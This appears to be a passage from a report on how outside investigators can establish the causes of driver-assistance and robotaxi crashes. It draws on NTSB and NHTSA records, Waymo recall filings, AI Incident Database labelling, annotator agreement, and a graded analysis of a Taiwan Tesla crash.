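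The record is also easy to misread. When the system has no vehicle to report, the module records the vehicle type as "Moving" by default, so six consecutive entries show both "No vehicle" and "Moving".

The BlueCruise module in the San Antonio car stored nothing about the crash, and Ford suggested that the impact may have cut its power. Data from other modules show that emergency braking was enabled but that the car never requested it. It is unknown whether the software had detected the stopped Honda. The board found that the system was unable "to detect and respond to" the Honda, which could mean either that it didn't detect the Honda or that it detected it and didn't respond.

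Ford itself learned of the San Antonio crash after two weeks, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, from the NTSB. The NTSB therefore recommended that NHTSA require new cars with Level 2 systems to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes. It also asked NHTSA to require them to record at least whether each system was available and engaged, any failed attempts to switch it on, its alerts to the driver and any faults.

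Those data would show whether the system was on. But the board's summary of the recommendation does not include the objects the car had detected among the data to be recorded, even though the board found that "system hazard detection" is among the critical information investigators can't reliably get. A recorder that met only the listed minimum would not let investigators test an OOD explanation. The board had asked for better data on automated driving controls in 2017, after the Williston crash.

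The NTSB publishes more than the other bodies. Anyone can read its BlueCruise report and its dockets, which hold the tables of recorded data. But the NTSB investigates only a handful of crashes involving driver assistance.

### NHTSA's 24 requests to Tesla

NHTSA can demand documents from a company without making it a partner in the investigation. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, is part of the agency's inquiry into Full Self-Driving (FSD) in poor visibility and is a good model for anyone drafting a request for crash data.

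| Request | What NHTSA asked for | How it helps a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Every US car that has used FSD, with its hardware version, and monthly mileage in each driving mode | Gives crash rates instead of counts |
| 3, 6 | How the sensors have detected objects since 2020, including a newer method of processing camera signals | Shows which sensors the crashed car could use |
| 4 | All messages and tests behind an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us" | Shows what engineers knew about relying on cameras alone |
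| 5 | How Tesla defines "regressions", and its tests before and after it moved to cameras alone | Shows whether performance got worse |
| 7–8 | Conditions that the system can't recognise, delays before warnings, and the greatest distances at which it detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | Shows whether a timely response was possible |
| 9 | For each crash, the software version, alerts, speed, logs, planned path, and video with and without annotations | Shows what the car detected and what it was about to do |
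| 10–11 | All tests related to the suspected defect, and every related change with the reason for it | Shows what fault Tesla thought it had |
| 12, 18–19 | Whether 15 public statements are accurate, and what Tesla tells drivers about the system's limits | Helps explain why a driver trusted the system |
| 13–14, 20–24 | The design of alerts and driver monitoring, and the kinds of misuse Tesla considered | Helps explain why a driver did not step in |
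| 15 | Training data, error counts and thresholds for two versions of the visibility warning | Shows whether the crash conditions were rare in training |
| 16–17 | The detection logic, and changes meant to reduce false braking, with their side effects | Shows whether fewer false alarms meant more missed hazards |

The answer to Request 8 can settle some cases by arithmetic. Suppose Tesla said its software can classify a vehicle in glare from at most 50 metres. A car at 110 km/h needs about 67 metres to stop under firm braking, so it would hit any stopped vehicle in such glare, even a familiar-looking one.

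Request 15 comes closest to the out-of-distribution (OOD) question. NHTSA asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the training, validation and test sets, and on what dates Tesla expanded or changed those sets. It also asks for ten randomly selected training examples of each condition that triggers the warning. An investigator of a crash with an overturned truck could adapt this request almost word for word. They could ask how many images of vehicles on their sides were in the training set before the crashed car's software was released and how often the detector missed such vehicles in tests, and request ten random examples.

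As written, NHTSA's request covers only the software that warns of poor visibility. The agency does not ask for the main object detector's training set, because the suspected defect is a failure to notice bad conditions and warn the driver. It also doesn't ask for model weights.

One of the 15 statements in request 12 is Tesla's post that FSD "can react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". Tesla based this claim on how far its cars collectively drive. NHTSA asks whether the claim matches what the system has demonstrated in testing or on the road.

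NHTSA gave Tesla until 12 August to answer. An incomplete or late answer carries the same daily penalty as a late crash report, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. The public can read all the questions but probably not all the answers, because Tesla submits two versions of each file it considers confidential, a full one for NHTSA and a redacted one for the public.

### What courts can order

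In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents, data and testimony from the other, and a judge can penalise a party that refuses. These demands can be as specific as NHTSA's, and in the lawsuit over the Key Largo crash, they eventually led to a jury seeing the driving computer's record. But someone has to sue first, and an investigator with no part in the case can't make demands.

Judges often issue protective orders, which let the other side's lawyers and experts study confidential material but not publish it. If the case settles, most of that material stays private. Tesla has quietly settled the suit over the fatal 2023 crash that prompted NHTSA's visibility inquiry, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026). The settlement doesn't limit what NHTSA can demand about the crash, but the evidence won't come out at a trial.

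Outsiders can ask a judge to unseal documents that the parties filed with the court, but they have a much weaker claim to material the parties only exchanged with each other. Some states put tighter limits on secrecy. Florida law, for example, bars court orders that would conceal a public hazard.

Even a party to a lawsuit may have to ask repeatedly for the manufacturer's data. *Tesla Told To Disclose Reported Events In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* (Minsky, 2026) describes a suit over a crash that killed a Tesla driver and his passenger. In July 2026 the judge upheld an earlier order that a Tesla engineer disclose all publicly reported incidents in an internal database. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* reports that, in what appears to be the same suit, the family asked the court for sanctions that would end the case, claiming that Tesla had repeatedly refused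 to hand over records of underbody impact tests. Those tests have little to do with perception, but a family seeking detector logs could face similar delays.

### Waymo's flood recall

A company that decides its product has a safety defect must file a recall report, and NHTSA publishes it, often within days. Unlike a crash narrative, the report must describe the defect, not just what happened.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi drove into floodwater in San Antonio. The water swept it into Salado Creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Waymo then recalled up to 3,791 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), submitted on 6 May, Waymo describes the defect in one sentence, saying that on faster roads its cars may slow but not stop when they detect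 a lane that may be too flooded to cross. Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank.

Waymo states in the filing that the car detected the water and "proceeded at reduced speed", so it did not simply mistake the flood for dry road. The failure came later, in judging the water or in deciding what to do about it.

At least three explanations remain. Waymo may have written a rule against stopping on faster roads, where a stationary car risks being hit from behind, which would fit the filing's emphasis on speed. The software may have underestimated the depth, perhaps because it had little training on deep water, which would be a kind of out-of-distribution failure. Or the car may have recognised the danger too late. At 40 mph, the speed limit there, a firm stop takes about 23 metres. The filing doesn't include the distance at which the car detected the water, its estimate of the depth or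 its speed when it entered.

Waymo's interim fix doesn't help much in choosing between the possible causes, because it uses weather restrictions and map changes to keep cars away from roads at risk of flooding, which would work whatever the cause. The company was still developing the final remedy when it filed, and that may reveal more.

The filing's chronology is also incomplete. It begins on 20 April, but WPXI reports that another empty Waymo had to be pulled from high water in San Antonio on 4 April. That earlier case might have shown whether the problem was confined to faster roads.

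Waymo explained more in its earlier school-bus recall. It left the cause field blank there too, but its description of the defect named the software release and explained how the cars came to drive on. It left the field blank again in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on freeway construction zones. An investigator should therefore read the whole filing even when the cause field is blank. If the filing doesn't explain the mechanism, NHTSA can still ask for it.

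### Recorder and investigation rules abroad

Some other countries require automated cars to record more than a US event data recorder does, or give investigators wider powers.

| Rule | Date | Cars covered | What it provides | What reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | In force since January 2021 | Cars with automated lane keeping (Level 3), in countries that apply the regulation | A log of when the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over or began an emergency manoeuvre | Nothing automatically; national law decides who can read the log |
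| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Law since May 2024; full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 | Cars that the government authorises as self-driving | Inspectors who can demand information and seize evidence | Potentially the inspectors' findings, once they have investigated something |
| China's GB 44497-2024 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Cars with automated driving (Level 3 and above) | A recorder for the automated system's operation, the driver's actions and the car's surroundings | Nothing automatically |

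The UN log would quickly settle a dispute like the one in Taiwan over whether the system was on. It does not have to include detected objects, so it would not show whether the car had detected the truck. China's standard is more promising for diagnosis because it also covers the car's surroundings, but its value will depend on how much detail the recorder keeps and whether independent experts can read it.

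The British inspectors will work somewhat like air accident investigators, looking for ways to reduce risk rather than assign blame. The Act also makes it an offence for a company to withhold certain safety information from the authorities, which is a stronger threat than a daily fine.

None of the three rules in the table covers ordinary Level 2 cars. The European Union has required event data recorders in all new cars sold since July 2024, including those with Level 2 systems. But it reserves the anonymised data for official accident research, and the recorders don't have to store what the cameras recognised.

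### US proposals and the aviation model

American proposals have also concentrated on automated driving. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which companies would accept closer review and more reporting, partly in return for easier exemptions from vehicle standards. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill, would require developers of automated driving systems to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe. A good safety case would have to address unfamiliar objects, but it would describe the system in general, not what one car detected before a crash.

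In aviation, by contrast, companies share data because the law or an agreement protects them when they do. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots about their own mistakes, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalise pilots for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Since 2007 airlines have also pooled flight data in a programme called ASIAS. The non-profit MITRE analyses the data, and the airlines see combined results instead of each other's records.

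Carmakers already share data on a small scale through the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, which began in 2018. They give vehicle data to MITRE, which combines them with police crash reports. A January 2025 study from the partnership found that automatic emergency braking cut rear-end crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. No single company had enough data to show this across the industry, and the published results don't identify any company.

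A similar pool could hold rare scenes that detectors had missed. If one company's car failed to recognise an overturned truck, the others could test their own software on the footage before their cars encountered one. The companies object that they compete on safety, which airlines mostly don't, and that a collection of rare scenes is expensive to build. A company with a large collection would give away more than it received.

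Critics can object that protected sharing might replace public disclosure. In aviation it does not, because airliners must carry flight recorders and official investigators publish their findings on serious accidents. Cars with Level 2 systems have no equivalent of either, so a confidential data pool alone could leave the public knowing no more than it does now.

The pool's operator could reduce that risk by answering questions from accident investigators. An investigator might ask how many companies' detectors miss a particular overturned truck, and the operator would give the number without naming the companies. The answer would help show how well public models can stand in for production software, though not what the crashed car had detected.

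## Stating a cause when the evidence is partial

Unless a court or regulator releases the car's record, an outside investigator must base a finding on footage, press reports and perhaps a track test. Readers need to see how much of that finding is evidence and how much is inference. The AI Incident Database has a labelling method designed for this problem, because news reports are often the database's only source.

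### Goals, methods and failure causes

*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) proposed the GMF method. It labels an AI system's goal (such as "Autonomous Driving"), its methods and technologies (such as "Visual Object Detection") and the technical causes of its failure. The cause closest to an out-of-distribution (OOD) explanation is "Generalization Failure". Annotators can add labels as needed.

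News reports nearly always reveal the goal, often give some idea of the methods, and seldom establish the cause. The workflow therefore starts with the goal and reaches the cause in six steps. For the Taiwan crash it would go roughly like this:

1. The annotator labels the goal from the reports, here "Autonomous Driving".
2. They look up earlier incidents with the same goal and note which methods those systems used.
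3. They collect what specialists know about the crash and the similar incidents, for instance that Teslas had both cameras and radar in 2020.
4. They choose the likely methods, such as visual object detection.
5. They search the database again, this time taking the methods into account.
6. They choose the likely failure causes, using the reports, the labels so far, the causes given for similar incidents and specialists' knowledge.

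The annotator links each label to a passage in a report, marks it "known" or "potential", and explains the choice in a comment. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines a known cause as one that "almost certainly" contributed to the failure, and a potential cause as one that "probably" did.

Pittaras and McGregor first tried the method on 41 incidents, assigning each an average of 3.78 technical causes. They marked 51.32% of all their labels as potential rather than known. That percentage probably understates the doubt about causes, because it includes the labels for goals. The published averages imply about 304 labels, of which 156 were potential and 49 were goals. If all the goals were known, 61% of the remaining labels were potential.

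Readers can mistake a list of four possible causes for a complete explanation in four parts. If each cause has a 60% chance of having contributed, and the causes are independent, the chance that all four did is only 13%. These separate probabilities don't show whether the causes worked together or are alternatives.

There is also no label for a cause that is possible but not probable, or for one the annotator considered and rejected. If an entry doesn't mention a sensor fault, readers can't tell whether the annotator ruled it out or never thought of it.

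By 2025, 188 incidents, about a quarter of the AI Incident Database, had GMF labels (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). The database has grown quickly since, reaching Incident 1618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026), but the detailed labels have not kept up. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes them as optional, inconsistently filled in and underused.

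MIT's *Incident View* now uses a large language model to classify the database's incidents and list possible causes. MIT says the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but describes the supporting article as forthcoming. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study of 10 incidents.

### How a wrong guess spreads

When there is little evidence about an incident, it is reasonable to infer its cause from similar incidents, as long as their causes were not guessed in the same way. If investigators had recovered data from 20 crashes into overturned trucks and found a missed detection in 15, that would be useful evidence about the next such crash.

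Suppose the first annotator of such a crash guesses "Generalization Failure" from a video. The next nine reports contain no technical details either, so their annotators follow the earlier labels. The database then lists the same cause for ten crashes, all based on one guess. If somebody later corrects the first label, the other nine stay wrong unless their annotators noted that they relied on it. Paeth and colleagues say that editors can upgrade or downgrade a label, but the six steps don't include checking the labels that depended on it.

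Even a well-established cause of one crash may not explain another. An annotator who attributed the Key Largo crash to a missed detection, as at Delray Beach, would have been wrong, because the Key Largo car had detected the SUV.

Linking a label to a passage helps readers check where the label came from, but it doesn't make a weak source stronger. Gizmodo's *Tesla Model 3 Drives Straight Into Overturned Truck* (2020) says of the Taiwan crash that Autopilot appears not to have detected the truck, and that similar failures had happened before, especially with large, immobile objects. An annotator could link a cause to that sentence, but Gizmodo inferred the failure from the video and the earlier crashes, so the label would be no better supported than one based on watching the video.

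### What agreement between annotators shows

Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If two annotators agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6. Neither Pittaras and McGregor nor Paeth and colleagues report such a figure for GMF, so the best evidence comes from other ways of classifying incidents.

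Agreement between labels varies a lot with the task. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers used a rulebook to sort production incidents into four kinds of root cause. When they relabelled 31 incidents, about 90% of the labels matched and kappa was 0.89. For *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), which classifies AI security incidents, two of its authors coded 16 incidents and disagreed most on the fields describing harm. ChatGPT's agreement with the human coders was around 0.55, lower than their agreement with each other.

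In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and an engineer at Meta separately classified 20 incidents and agreed on every one. The engineer had only the class definitions and the incident descriptions. One incident, a Waymo lighting error, was on the border between two classes, and both annotators chose the same class because the named cause was a gap in the test data. Their agreement is good evidence that the definitions are clear, but it is no evidence that the named cause was right, since neither of them investigated the incident.

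This applies to experts as well. If five perception engineers read the same three articles about the Taiwan crash and all suspect that the truck's position was the cause, their knowledge of detectors is useful, but their opinions still rest on one set of footage and one driver's statement. An investigator should ask each expert what evidence they have seen and count the underlying sources instead of the experts.

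A better test would measure whether annotators are right by having them label crashes such as Key Largo and Tempe using only the early press reports, then comparing their labels with the recovered data. Nobody appears to have published such a test for GMF.

### Grades for a cause

An investigator can keep GMF's passages and comments but use more grades. The investigator grades each cause on whether it contributed to the crash, so two causes can both get a high grade.

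| Grade | What the evidence shows | Closest GMF label |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The car's record or an equally direct test shows the cause at work, and the evidence rules out the main alternatives | Known |
| Moderate | At least two independent sources support the cause, and the main alternatives fit the evidence less well | Potential |
| Weak | The cause fits the evidence, but so does at least one alternative | None |
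| Unlikely | The evidence counts against the cause, and nothing specific supports it | None |
| No grade | The available evidence doesn't bear on the cause | None |

The last row matters because investigators often feel they have to name a cause. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) calls declining to name one "principled abstention" and treats it as a valid finding. The framework estimates trends in harm, not the causes of single crashes, but its rule that an estimate is only as certain as its least certain part is also useful here. For example, a finding that Autopilot missed the truck can't be stronger than the evidence that Autopilot was on.

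### The verdict on the Taiwan crash

| Possible cause | Supporting evidence | Opposing evidence | Grade | Record that would change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar pose | The truck lay on its side with its roof facing the car; image models have often failed on objects turned this way; at Fontana, Autopilot failed to recognise an overturned trailer | The car may also have missed a standing man, which the truck's pose can't explain | Weak | The car's list of detected objects, with confidence scores |
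| Radar filtering | The truck was stationary, and a hedge at the bend returned echoes of its own | The camera should have offered a second chance to detect the truck; the roof was not metal, so the echo may have been too weak to need filtering | Weak | Radar detections before and after filtering |
| Sensor fault, including glare | Low sun may have overexposed the white roof | The morning was clear, the sun was to the left, and the car held its lane | Weak | Original frames from the forward cameras |
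| Attack | None reported | The truck had tipped over in traffic minutes earlier | Unlikely | Police photographs showing an altered marking or a device at the scene |
| Driver factors | The driver said he expected the car to stop; the braking came late; other drivers avoided the truck | Nobody has published a measurement of how far away he could have seen it | Moderate | A measured sight line from the left lane |

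The evidence therefore supports a finding that the driver's late response probably contributed to the crash, but it doesn't show why the car failed to respond in time.

The Fontana crash is the best reason to consider the truck's pose a possible cause of the Taiwan crash, but it isn't enough for a moderate grade. It happened in the dark nearly a year later, and the salvaged computer shows only what the Fontana car failed to recognise.

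Another crash is weak evidence against the pose explanation. In March 2022, a Model 3 on Autopilot ran into the back of a bright yellow road repair truck in Taiwan, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 221*. That truck was upright, so these cars could hit a truck even when it wasn't in an unusual pose. The evidence is weak because the driver admitted that he wasn't paying attention, and the software may have changed since 2020.

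The sensor grade covers very different faults. If Autopilot was steering, the forward cameras are unlikely to have failed completely, because the software needed them to follow the lane. Overexposure of one white patch is more plausible, but it would not have hidden the man. Radar filtering and the truck's pose could also have acted together.

The driver's grade is the easiest to change, because an outsider could measure the sight line. The case against him would be stronger if he had a clear view of the truck from 220 metres, and weaker if a bend hid it until the last 97 metres.

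The AI Incident Database's own public entry for incident 218 is much less specific. It lists GMF among the taxonomies applied but shows no GMF goal, method or cause, and neither does a copy from September 2026, the database's *インシデント 218*. Both give a machine-made classification from a separate MIT taxonomy, "Lack of capability or robustness", with the AI as the main cause and no intent to cause harm.

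The label "unintentional" is consistent with the low grade for an attack as the cause. "Lack of capability or robustness" could cover an unfamiliar pose, a radar rule or poor handling of glare, so it doesn't help to choose between them. The 2022 crash into the upright truck has the same classification. Naming the AI as the main cause goes further than the evidence allows. However, MIT defines the field for the main cause as the one "presented" in the reports, and the press mostly presented the crash as an Autopilot failure.

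Under GMF's definitions, an annotator should not list "Generalization Failure" even as a potential cause, because the evidence doesn't show that it probably contributed. The comment field is a good place to explain that.

### Wording the finding

A finding should state the cause, how strong the finding is, the evidence for it, the most likely alternative cause, and which record would change the conclusion. "May have contributed" suits a weak finding and "probably contributed" a moderate one. Phrases such as "consistent with" need care, because footage consistent with a missed detection is usually consistent with several other faults too.

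For a weak finding, the investigator of the Taiwan crash could write:

> The truck's position may have contributed to the crash, but the evidence is weak. The truck lay on its side, and image-recognition software can miss objects in that position. A rule against braking for stationary objects would explain the crash equally well. Only the driver's statement indicates that Autopilot was on. The car's list of detected objects could confirm or rule out the truck's position as a contributing cause.

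Now suppose that a track test used the same model and software version, and that a phone video from inside the car turned up showing Autopilot on. The finding could then be moderate:

> The truck's orientation probably contributed to the crash. In track tests, a car with the same software hit an overturned dummy truck in 9 of 10 runs and an upright one in 1 of 10. A passenger's video shows that Autopilot was on shortly before the crash. Glare remains a possible alternative, because the tests did not reproduce the low sun. The original camera frames would show whether glare hid the truck.

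A strong finding would need the car's record as well. Suppose Tesla released it and ran the crash video through the original software in front of an independent expert:

> The car's software failed to detect the truck because the truck was lying on its side, and this failure contributed to the crash. The car's record shows that Autopilot was on, the camera image was clear and the list of detected objects did not include the truck. The same software missed the truck again when Tesla replayed the video, but detected it from 120 metres when the video was edited to show it upright. The record also shows that the driver did not brake until the car was 30 metres from the point of impact. Tesla has not disclosed the training data, so this finding does not establish how many overturned trucks it contained.
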